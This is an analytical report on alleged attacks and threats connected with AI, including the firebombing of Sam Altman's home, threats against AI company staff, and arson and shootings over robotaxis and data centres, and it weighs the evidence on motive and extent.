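Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, his tone hardened, and he described AI development as "a race to the grave".

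On 3 December 2025 (date from Fortune, 2026), he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI (2026) said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, and that moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him out of caution. It also said that he had no role in the organisation, attended no events and received no support from it. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

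Between January and March 2026 he published six long posts on Substack. The Decoder quoted from one called "A Eulogy for Man", in which he compared the arrival of superior AI to the conquest of less advanced peoples by more advanced ones. He blamed the danger on a few insecure men who had made the choice for everyone. He then praised the warrior and the martyr, describing the warrior as willing to kill for his ideas as well as die for them. He asked readers to follow the spirit of both and closed with what reads like a farewell.

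In early 2026 he also posted on the forum of Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience. He asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting after being told it would, according to Stop AI's account in a CNN report carried by KRDO.

The progression from worry to attack looks steady in hindsight but would have been much harder to see at the time. A campaigner promoting a petition might also write that it is time to act, and people often praise warriors without planning to hurt anyone. The defendant's lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The available messages do not contradict her, since he could have argued for lawful measures for most of two years and then given up on them.

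His writings show that he feared extinction months before his arrest, so he did not invent this concern afterwards to justify himself. The "Eulogy" and the question to Stop AI also show that he was thinking about violence by early 2026. Some weeks passed between these writings and the attack, and nobody has publicly explained what changed in that time. The writings also don't show what part the online groups played. He may have picked up some of his ideas there, or arrived with them already formed. The two forums' rules against violent talk may have discouraged him for a while, or he may have kept his plans to himself.

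### The charges and the defence

Moreno-Gama faces two separate prosecutions, because California and the federal government can each charge the same conduct under their own laws.

| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over Altman's home | Eight, including two counts of attempted murder, arson of a gate, and igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives; possession of an unregistered firearm |
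| Charges over OpenAI's headquarters | Three: attempted arson of an occupied building, possession of flammable material, and attempted criminal threats | No separate charge |
| Maximum penalty | Life in prison | 20 years for the property charge, with a minimum of five, and 10 years for the firearm charge |
| Plea | Not guilty, 5 May 2026 | None reported |

The federal firearm charge doesn't concern a gun. Federal law classes an incendiary device as a firearm, and nobody had registered this one.

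Neither prosecutor has charged terrorism. Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) left out this condition and reported that the office was already treating the attack as terrorism. The document excerpts in the complaint are directed at AI executives and investors, not the government. That may make the required purpose hard to prove, as it was in the state case against Luigi Mangione.

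Prosecutors alleged in the SF District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets. They said he meant to kill Altman and anyone else in the house, and chose an hour when Altman would be asleep. Matt Cobo, then the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted, and extremely serious", according to KQED (2026). The judge ordered Moreno-Gama held without bail as a danger to the public and barred him from contacting the people on the list.

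Ward calls the case "a property crime at best". She says her client has a history of autism and mental illness and was in an acute crisis. She accuses prosecutors of exploiting his illness to win the support of a billionaire. Before the attack, he worked at a pizzeria and attended community college. His parents said he had never been arrested before and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of mental illness. She saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home appears*.

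The two sides disagree about whether he intended to kill. Attempted murder requires that intention and a direct step towards carrying it out, but not an injury, so the charge can stand even though nobody was hurt. The document, if he wrote it, is strong evidence that he meant to kill, while the burnt gate alone would be weak evidence.

They also disagree about his state of mind. Evidence of planning does not rule out psychosis, because a person who has lost touch with reality in some respects may still be able to book a journey, write a long text and find a building. California juries may consider a mental disorder when they decide whether a defendant actually formed the intention to kill. An insanity defence is harder to establish, because the defendant must show that he could not understand what he was doing or could not tell that it was wrong.

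### What has happened since April

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state court on 5 May, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. At the next reported hearing, on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). In diversion, a judge suspends the prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and may dismiss the charges if he completes it successfully. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment, but that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the moment.

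The diagnosis supports the claim that he is ill and makes Jenkins's statement in April look premature, but it does not establish that he was psychotic on 10 April. Under San Francisco Superior Court's *Mental Health Diversion Procedures* (2026), the report on a defendant's eligibility covers whether the defendant was diagnosed with a qualifying disorder at any time in the past five years. The news reports do not name the disorder, and no court has ruled on how it affected him that morning.

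In July the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. No public report appears to describe its outcome or confirm that it took place. Coverage of the federal case stops earlier, with a preliminary hearing planned for 12 May. As of early December 2026, no conviction, changed plea or trial date has been reported in either case.

### How strong the evidence is

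The first of the three tests for incidents of this kind is what has been proven, and the case against Moreno-Gama is still an accusation because nobody has yet tested the prosecution's evidence at a trial. The evidence that he was the attacker looks strong, since police arrested him at the second location with incendiary devices and have video from both locations. His lawyers' public statements have focused on his intentions and health and have not suggested that someone else was responsible.

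The evidence of motive is unusually good because a detailed text, apparently written before the attack, is supported by months of earlier posts on the same subject. If the text is authentic, his own reason for attacking Altman was fear of extinction. Psychosis would not rule out that reason, but it could change how important it was. People who become psychotic often build their delusions from the worries of the society around them, and in that case AI might explain his choice of target better than it explains his turn to violence.

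There is no evidence that a group directed or helped the suspect, but police have considered whether he had an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle. The suspect checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in far northern California, and returned the next day. Nobody has explained the trip. Police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered in his name.

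The woman's request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she could have been a friend who knew nothing of his plans. There is no report that police have identified her or that prosecutors have charged anyone else. The authorities contacted the other AI leaders named in the document and found no specific threat to them. For now, "lone actor" is the best description of the accused, though that could change if investigators find the woman.

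### The gunfire two days later

In the early hours of Sunday 12 April, police investigated a possible gunshot near the same home. Their statement, quoted by Gizmodo, said a car with two people in it had passed a residence at about that time. Surveillance footage reportedly showed the passenger put a hand out of the window and apparently fire once.

Police traced the car and arrested a 23-year-old man and the car's owner, a 25-year-old woman from San Francisco. They seized three firearms. Gizmodo presented the incident, which came soon after the firebombing, as an alleged second attack on Altman's home. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News the next day that the incident had no connection with Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home.

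Police booked both people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun, according to SFist (2026). Fox News wrote that they had been charged, but prosecutors decide on charges after a booking, and no report of such a decision has appeared. Police did not book them for shooting at an inhabited house, which is a separate and more serious offence under Californian law.

The arrests establish very little about what the pair did and nothing about their motive, which should be listed as unknown. No writing, statement or online history connects either person with AI, and no link to any group has emerged. Unless new evidence appears, the incident should not be counted as an anti-AI attack. Counting it would double the number of attacks on Altman's home based only on where and when a gun went off.

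### What a single case can show

The firebombing is the clearest documented case in which fear of human extinction appears to have motivated an alleged attempt to kill. If the prosecution's account is right, at least one person has acted violently on beliefs about AI risk.

One attack is almost no evidence of how often such attacks happen. If they occurred independently at a steady average rate, seeing exactly one in a year would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. Even this wide range assumes independence, which is doubtful because one attack can encourage or discourage another, and the document's author wanted people to copy him.

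One case cannot show that fear of human extinction from AI caused the violence. Moreno-Gama had that fear, but his lawyers say he was also seriously ill, and very little is public about the rest of his life. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare him with people who shared his fear but not his illness, and with people who had a similar illness but no interest in AI. Most people in both groups never attack anyone.

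## Who else has been threatened in disputes over AI?

Five months before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. He disappeared around the same time, and nobody has publicly established whether he meant to hurt anyone. Many other threats are just as hard to judge. People have threatened AI companies' staff online, in person and in conversations with a chatbot, and campaigners have complaints of their own.

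### The lockdown and Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, who was 27, had organised protests under the name "No AGI" before helping to start Stop AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. At a protest outside OpenAI in February 2025, he told KQED that nobody could prove that something smarter than humans "will stay safe forever", and he compared the danger to the way humans have wiped out other species. A 2024 Stop AI press release also quoted him as saying he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

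Stop AI alleged in a public statement that in the third week of November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman named the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner also made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and Hall feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people who work at AI companies. The group said it kept him away from the money, told the police of its concerns and expelled him. According to the statement, members met him later on the day of the alleged assault, when he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he was an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty. A fellow activist quoted by Techdirt wrote that Kirchner had left his phone and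 laptop behind.

Shortly before 11 a.m. that Friday, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man near OpenAI's offices. According to Goldman, callers said that Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". WIRED reported that a voice on a police radio recording named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told employees to stay inside and sent them three pictures of him. It advised them to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

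All the public evidence of a threat is second-hand. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, which is hard to reconcile with what the callers told police. The group had also passed its fears to the police and to AI companies, so some of the warnings that seemed to confirm one another may have come from the same few people. The report about weapons is even weaker, because the members who had seen Kirchner that week believed he had none and could not get any. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable, because Kirchner had been to its offices before and a false alarm would only disrupt an afternoon.

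Police were still looking for him in early December. Hall, the man he had allegedly assaulted, spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reports that Hall feared Kirchner might turn violent or harm himself. The disappearance also damaged the group's legal campaign. Stop AI members faced a criminal trial over protests at OpenAI and had served Altman with a subpoena, an order to give evidence, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Members say the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed the court date set for discussing it.

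He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. There appear to be no reports of a later sighting, or of any charge over the alleged threat or the assault. His fear of AI is well documented, but the quarrel that week was over money, and the people closest to him were worried about his state of mind. He is best described as a missing man accused of making a threat, because the evidence does not show that he attacked an AI company.

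### Threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man got into Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco by following an employee who had swiped a badge. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), describes the incident based on records of it. The man showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence, and police made no arrest. The guard could not have known whether this was a sincere warning, a delusion or a disguised threat, and the published account does not establish which it was.

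The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children. He called it "punishment" for something he accused the company of stealing. If that was his real motive, he had a personal grievance and was not trying to prevent human extinction. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reported other cases of people who applied to AI companies, sometimes under false names, and then posted hateful messages or threatened staff. San Francisco police records seen by Ellis and colleagues show several responses to threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

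Some people have made threats in conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, Anthropic told police that a user of its chatbot, Claude, had written that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard later found the man, who said he had been joking. Boguslaw wrote in the American Prospect in September 2026 that Anthropic had refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (December 2026) counted at least nine reports by the company to police that year, five of them about threats in Claude conversations. Anthropic gave police identifying information about the users, even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

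Threats have also been made far from California. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) described a raid that followed a November conversation in which the man threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently in jest, after Claude's answers annoyed him. Angry customers also threaten banks and telephone companies, and a remark like this is not evidence of hostility to AI itself.

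A company that reads such a message will find it hard to decide whether to report it, because very few of the people who write one are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million users, that one in a million of them jokes each year about attacking its maker, and that one other person threatens to do so in earnest. The company then sees 101 threats, 100 of them jokes. If it reports them all, police will visit 100 harmless people to find one dangerous one. If it reports only those that look serious, it may miss the real threat, since someone planning violence can sound flippant. Police have an even harder task if they receive a name without the conversation, because they cannot judge the tone or see what came before.

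Protesters have also entered or blocked offices without threatening anyone. In February 2025 police arrested demonstrators who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, went to jail that December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours in August 2026 before they were removed. Employees may still find such protests frightening, especially if they cannot get out. PauseAI US has cited the blocking of exits as one reason it parted with Stop AI's founders.

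### How the companies have responded

After the events of 10 April, OpenAI's security team asked staff not to let anyone follow them into the building. The man with the envelope entered Anthropic's building that way a few days later. Bodyguards and secure homes cost far more than office rules like this, and Il Post reported that AI companies are spending millions of dollars to protect executives and other prominent staff.

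Il Post reported that nearly 40% of leading technology companies disclosed spending on executives' security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier, but it gave no breakdown by company. American rules require listed companies to disclose such spending when it counts as a benefit to an executive. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held in 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of what they spent. The rise cannot be attributed to AI alone, because it began before most of the incidents in this section, and the killing of a health insurance executive in New York in December 2024 alarmed companies across industries.

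To spot trouble early, Anthropic also keeps a list of persons of interest. It told the Journal that it uses the list to follow "concerning behavior over time," and several people involved in incidents it reported to police were already on it. That suggests the list identifies some of the right people, but its accuracy also depends on how many people on it never did anything, and the company has not published that number.

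The monitoring covers protests as well as threats. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city in a podcast recorded in 2025. A company that sells alerts about breaking events gave his team about an hour's notice that a protest would start earlier than planned. The team changed the executive's route and used a service entrance to the hotel. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and hostile states.

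Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach to dissent, a phrase that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, traced to Philip K. Dick's science fiction. His objection has some force, because a company that lists activism beside terrorism may come to treat lawful critics as suspects, and people who know they are being watched may stay home. But a company can avoid a crowd without interfering with anyone's right to protest, and Boguslaw gives no example of a peaceful demonstrator whom Anthropic reported to the police. The reports to police known in any detail concern people who threatened violence, whether or not they meant it.

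Security at AI companies depends on guards, many of whom are badly paid. In the late summer of 2026, the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike, and their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. In response, Anthropic emailed its employees that it was best to work from home.

### Fears of sabotage inside the laboratories

Locked doors and guards do not protect a company from its own employees. Someone with legitimate access could corrupt, delete or leak a model, or disable the equipment it runs on. An outsider might get the same access by being hired under a false identity. This is a particular concern at AI companies because many of their employees think the technology could kill everyone, and one of them might decide they had a duty to sabotage the work.

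Alarmed employees have publicly taken much milder steps than sabotage. They have resigned with a warning, as Jacob Coxon did, or signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Sabotage is secret by nature, so these public steps cannot prove that nobody has tried it, but they do show that people with this fear have other ways to act on it.

The clearest recorded case of insider sabotage at an AI developer has no known connection with fears about AI. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company said its commercial products were unaffected, and it later sued the intern.

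On 13 October, prosecutors announced that they had charged an OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The next day, Constantin (2026) reported on a court filing about the engineer's travel plans in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. The ticket may persuade a judge that the engineer is likely to flee, but it does not explain the motive for the alleged recording. Possible motives include spying for a competitor or a government, a dispute at work and curiosity. The accusation is of eavesdropping rather than damage, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that people who fear AI are sabotaging laboratories.

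### Complaints from campaigners and writers

Hall, a campaigner against AI, was the only person reported to have been physically assaulted in the Kirchner affair. His case is easy to overlook because the lockdown at a famous company drew most of the attention.

Campaigners also complain of guilt by association. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she was being "really smeared" with a connection to the attack on Altman's home, which happened while she was travelling to Washington to meet members of Congress. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. Neither woman described a threat. Unfair suspicion can damage a reputation and encourage abuse, but by the standard applied to the companies, it is not itself a threat.

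A subpoena can be unpleasant to receive, but it is a demand for evidence that a judge can review or cancel, which makes it different from a threat of harm. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that lobbies for AI regulation, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages. He regarded it as intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. A few weeks later Altman received a subpoena in front of a theatre audience.

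Doxxing, the publication of someone's private details, can put people in danger even without an explicit threat. One alleged example is the list of addresses in the document that police say Daniel Moreno-Gama carried. An earlier complaint came from the rationalist community. In June 2020 the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex as Scott Alexander took it offline because the New York Times planned to print his full name. He said he had received death threats and that exposure could harm his patients. The newspaper published his name the following year, and its defenders pointed out that he was an influential writer whose identity was already easy to discover. Naming a public figure in a news story serves a different purpose from compiling a list of targets, but the person named may face some of the same risks.

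### Why nobody can give a total

Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for corporate security departments, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to Il Post. That could mean a rise from 10 to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000, which would represent very different levels of danger. The firebombing also happened in the middle of this period, and people joke about, praise and quote famous attacks. Liferaft sells protection against the threats it counts, so it should publish its method, but this doesn't mean the rise is imaginary. Its figure also combines threats to people with threats to buildings, and doesn't show how many were aimed at others involved in these disputes, such as local officials who vote on data centres.

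Police reports are firmer evidence, but their number depends on who chooses to report. Anthropic's nine reports in 2026 partly reflect its decision to pass on remarks made to Claude. A company that ignored such remarks would file fewer reports even if it faced the same threats. Companies also have reasons to keep threats private, since publicity can frighten staff, inspire imitators and reveal how their security works. Much of what is known about threats to Anthropic and OpenAI comes from records that journalists obtained in San Francisco. Google DeepMind does not appear in those records, but its headquarters are in London, so its staff may still have been threatened.

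Threats against people without a security department are probably the least visible. A researcher, campaigner or reporter who receives a vicious message may delete it, block the sender or tell a few friends, and never report it to the police. If the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars receives the same message, security staff may log it and a newspaper may eventually report it. Comparing published cases would therefore make executives look more threatened than their critics even if both received the same number of threats.

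## Why have robotaxis and data centres been attacked?

People have burned driverless taxis, fired at a councillor's front door and threatened companies that build data centres. The known reasons are mostly local or unrelated to AI, and in several cases nobody has published a motive, but news coverage often treats these incidents as one revolt against AI.

### Burned and vandalised robotaxis

The first organised campaign against robotaxis had clear aims and did little damage. In summer 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. It complained that the cars filmed the public and obstructed buses and fire engines. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from a research group that studies extremism, calls such opposition "largely symbolic".

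The best-known fire happened on 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown. Several dozen people surrounded an empty car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. They broke its windows and sprayed it with graffiti, according to AsAmNews' *Suspect identified in SF Chinatown Waymo arson* (2024). Quartz described a video in which people hit the car with skateboards and somebody shouts for others to set it on fire. Someone then threw a firework inside. The fire destroyed the car but injured nobody.

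Police arrested a man in February over several vehicle fires, including the Waymo fire in Chinatown, according to Slashdot's *San Francisco Police Make Arrest In Waymo Chinatown Arson Case*. They did not name him or identify the other fires. In late March, detectives searched a 14-year-old boy's home and said they had found evidence linking him to the Chinatown fire, according to Local News Matters' *San Francisco police identify teen suspected in Waymo autonomous vehicle arson case* (2024). Prosecutors charged him, but no outcome appears to be public, which is normal in juvenile cases.

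San Franciscans had reasons to be angry with robotaxis that winter. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise had dragged an injured pedestrian along the road, and a Waymo had hit a cyclist four days before the fire. But nobody in the crowd is known to have mentioned either accident, or jobs, or AI. Quartz called the crowd an angry mob, though it may just have been rowdy on a night of fireworks. Celebrating crowds have also burned conventional vehicles, such as a city bus in Los Angeles after the Dodgers won the World Series in October 2024.

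On 8 June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles, people burned at least five Waymo cars near the city centre, and the company suspended its service there. Graffiti on the cars cursed the immigration agency. Some commentators suggested that protesters saw the cars as surveillance devices, since they carry many cameras and police had previously obtained Waymo footage for an investigation. This is plausible, but Waymo said it did not believe anyone had singled out its cars, which happened to be in the area. People also threw hired electric scooters, which suggests that they used whatever was nearby. Police made hundreds of arrests over the following days, but mostly for refusing to disperse, so the total is weak evidence about who set the fires.

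In other cases, one person is accused of damaging many cars. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism, alleging that he damaged Waymo cars on 17 occasions between 24 and 26 June 2024. He pleaded not guilty. In August 2025 the same office charged a 45-year-old man over several more incidents (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). Anyone counting incidents could mistake the 17 attributed to the first man for widespread public anger. The cars' cameras recorded all 17, so police also hear about damage to a Waymo that might go unreported on an ordinary parked car.

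### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's City-County Council. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

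Gibson had supported a data centre that Metrobloks wants to build in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighbourhood in his district. Several accounts, including Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*, say that he voted for it, though WRTV, a local station, reported that the approval came from the city's Metropolitan Development Commission, a few days before the shooting. Gibson said afterwards that he still supported the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) noted that opposition to data centres was widespread in the county but had not turned violent before.

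Police did not get a report of the gunfire until just after 9 a.m. They called it an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation, according to WFYI (2026). Moneywise reported soon after the attack that police had made no arrests. Eight months on, there appears to be no later report of an arrest, so the attacker is still unknown.

The note is good evidence of what the attacker wanted, since whoever fired the shots presumably left it, but not of why they wanted it. Someone worried about electricity bills or someone who hates AI could have written those three words. The timing and the choice of a district councillor suggest that the attacker's concern was the local project. Frightening Gibson might conceivably have affected that project, but it could hardly have slowed the development of AI.

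Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, attributes attacks on local officials to a "substitution effect". As executives hire bodyguards, he argues in Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek report, attackers turn to people who are easier to reach. Officials do have less protection, but the shooting came four days before the attack on Sam Altman's home, so it was not a response to the extra security that followed. Nothing suggests that Gibson's attacker first considered an executive. A simpler explanation is that local officials decide whether a data centre gets built, and the people they anger live nearby.

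### Attacks and threats over data centres

The most serious alleged attack on property in the United States was in Mesa, Arizona. On 21 June 2026 an explosion and fire damaged an electrical substation that supplies a nearby data centre (Rossmann, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse Xander McLendon, 23, of trying to place a homemade bomb there. It burned him, and he called the emergency services. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026) put the damage at nearly $148,000 and identified the data centre as Apple's. McLendon pleaded not guilty in November to five charges, including arson and burglary.

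No motive has been reported for the Mesa explosion. The only link with AI is the customer the substation serves, and people attack substations for many reasons. Two men near Tacoma, Washington, cut the power to thousands of homes on Christmas Day 2022 so that one of them could burgle a shop. The Mesa explosion belongs in the "unknown" category until there is evidence of motive from the accused or his writings.

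The motive is just as unclear in Fayetteville, Georgia, where managers partly evacuated a data centre in November 2026 after a shooting threat. WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) says that somebody phoned in the threat. But Focal News' *Fayetteville police probe shooting threat found at QTS data center* (2026) says that the threat was a note, and that police found no active threat. The second report also mentions a dispute over water pollution at the site, but an employee with a grudge could just as easily have made the threat.

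Several threats are more clearly connected with local building projects. In February 2026 police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to shoot a developer's employees, according to Heatmap. The next month a Californian company sued activists, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved in its project. That allegation needs particular caution, because the company has an interest in making its opponents look dangerous. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* reports that deputies in El Centro, California, arrested a 22-year-old for allegedly threatening a developer in a Facebook group.

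In May, Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned over what she described as death threats. The dispute concerned a huge data centre for Stargate, a project involving OpenAI and Oracle. Zink's board had voted against rezoning farmland for it, but construction went ahead after a legal settlement, and residents blamed the board. In one message described by the Miami Herald, the sender wished that board members would die of Lyme disease. This is vicious but not a threat to act, though the distinction may not reassure an official with no security staff.

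Complaints about data centres also surfaced in the case of a much larger alleged plot. In June 2026 prosecutors charged five people with conspiring to murder people at a martial arts event at the White House. One suspect's mother had told police that her son had joined an online group with grievances about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres "taking up all the water in communities". The alleged targets were spectators and senior officials, so anger about data centres was at most one contributor to hatred of the government.

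In July 2026 members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. They said they objected to its use of electricity and to the undemocratic power of a few very rich people, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The group's name refers to the loss of species and the collapse of the climate, not to the destruction of humanity by machines.

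The worst damage to data centres in 2026 came from a war between states and is not evidence of popular hostility to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that drones hit Amazon's facilities in the Middle East in March, causing temporary outages, and that Iran warned other American companies could be next.

### What lawful opponents want

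Opponents of data centres have been very successful without violence. The research firm Data Center Watch estimates that they blocked or delayed projects worth about $98 billion between March and June 2025. That figure includes delayed projects, which can still go ahead, as residents of Saline Township discovered, so the value of the projects they stopped is smaller. Fortune (2026) reported that developers were increasingly losing local planning fights. *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (Kubersky, 2026) reported that opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects by July 2026. That month, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted for a permanent ban.

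Voters have also removed officials. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats after supporting a $6 billion data centre, and in North Carolina, David Batts unseated a four-term commissioner. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) says that Batts had earlier issued "a threat" to run against the board's members in the primary.

A Gallup poll in 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and hundreds of opposition groups were active in 42 states by the end of 2025. The movement's known arrests are mostly trivial. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026) describes the arrests of a farmer in Oklahoma who overran his speaking time by a few seconds and a teacher in Kansas who clapped. Counting such cases alongside shootings and death threats as "escalation" exaggerates how violent the movement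 is.

Between July 2025 and July 2026 the Soufan Center collected posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit. The most common complaints were about electricity, including its price and the strain on the grid, and about the use and pollution of water. People also objected to land seizures. For example, a family in Georgia faced the forced sale of their home for a new power line. Complaints about noise and ugliness were less common, probably because they come mainly from people who live next to a site.

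Some of these grievances are better founded than others. Electricity costs in the United States have risen 42% since 2019, according to a Brookings report cited by the Miami Herald, but data centres are only one cause. The promised jobs often do not materialise. Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) explains that a finished data centre may employ only 20 to 50 people because it is essentially a warehouse of servers.

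The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language that year, a small fraction of the total. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment. Many other posts were jokes or pictures of guillotines with no specific target. People also applauded real violence. Under a post about the Indianapolis shooting in a Facebook group against data centres, the top comment, that officials should be afraid of an armed population, had nearly 640 likes when Heatmap checked. Liking a comment is far from committing violence, but the likes show that some of the movement's sympathisers approve of intimidation.

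### Is this "anti-AI direct action"?

Direct action means pursuing an aim oneself instead of asking officials or courts to act. An attack is anti-AI direct action only if the attacker wanted to obstruct AI, and few of these incidents meet that standard. The Dutch protest comes closest, although the protesters' stated objections were to corporate power and electricity use. The campaigners with traffic cones wanted driverless cars off their streets and said little about AI elsewhere. The note in Indianapolis expressed opposition to data centres. No statement about AI is known from the incidents in Chinatown, Mesa or Fayetteville.

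When attackers have not stated an aim, commentators have often supplied one. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described an "escalating pattern of violence" that included the firebombing, the gunfire two days later and the shooting in Indianapolis. The same paragraph also discussed the election in Festus, which was not violent. Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, has said that "attacking a data center means attacking AI as a system". This is her interpretation, and it may be true of some attackers, but a resident who wants the building moved to another county would not agree.

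Other researchers are more careful. Veilleux-Lepage's study for West Point, *Beyond Misuse* (2026), discusses the Altman and Indianapolis cases together but says no court has established the allegations. He told Newsweek that the opposition is a "grievance structure" rather than a movement, meaning that people with different politics can share a target. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* likewise warns that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. This view is more useful because it explains why data centres attract so many kinds of anger without assuming that the attackers agree about AI.

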